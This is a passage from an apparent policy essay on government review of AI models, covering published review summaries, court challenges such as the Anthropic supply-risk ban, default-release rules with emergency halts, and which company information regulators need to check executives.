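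Public summaries of government reviews let outsiders notice unequal treatment. De Mooy proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, along with prompt notice of any restriction. If reviews always took 30 days for one company and five for a rival on good terms with the administration, journalists could ask why. But an administration can stop publishing the summaries. De Mooy writes that days after the June order, the administration reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing reports on its assessments.

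Courts are the strongest safeguard in this list, because a judge can order the government to stop. Judge Lin did so within a month of the ban on Anthropic. A month is fast for a court, but the nineteen-day shutdown of Fable and the delay to GPT-5.6 were both over in less time. A company also has to be willing to sue a government whose approval it will need again. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, fewer firms may refuse.

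De Mooy suggests letting the developer release its model when the review period ends unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives written reasons. The developer could appeal the decision to another authority. This would remove most of the leverage the government gains by staying silent. But an understaffed agency could run out of time to review a dangerous model, so the government would also need an emergency power like the 72-hour halt orders in ARI's plan.

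### Whether an ignorant state is safer

Someone might conclude from these failures that governments should know as little as possible. Officials who had never heard of an unreleased model couldn't demand it for the army or delay its launch. This protection also wouldn't depend on honest inspectors or brave judges.

However, in the worst treatment of a developer so far, the administration used its buying power, a procurement law and the president's social media account against Anthropic, none of which required knowledge of unreleased models. Ignorance may also make a government act more crudely, because officials who can't tell which model is dangerous have more reason to restrict all of them.

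If governments knew little about AI development, there would also be almost nobody to check company leaders. Staff and shareholders might not find out in time that an executive was using a model to gain power, and only a government can compel the company to answer questions. Amodei used his control over Claude to refuse to allow mass surveillance, but another chief executive could agree to it or carry it out for private gain.

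To keep a company's leaders in check, officials need to know how capable its strongest model is, who can use it, whether its safeguards work and what has gone wrong. They rarely need the model's weights, a stock of unrepaired software flaws or the company's commercial plans, which would add more to a government's power than to its ability to protect people. A law could require developers to give several bodies the information needed for oversight, and forbid agencies to collect weights, flaws or commercial plans without a court's approval. A government that wanted a model for its army could still ask to buy it, and the company could refuse.
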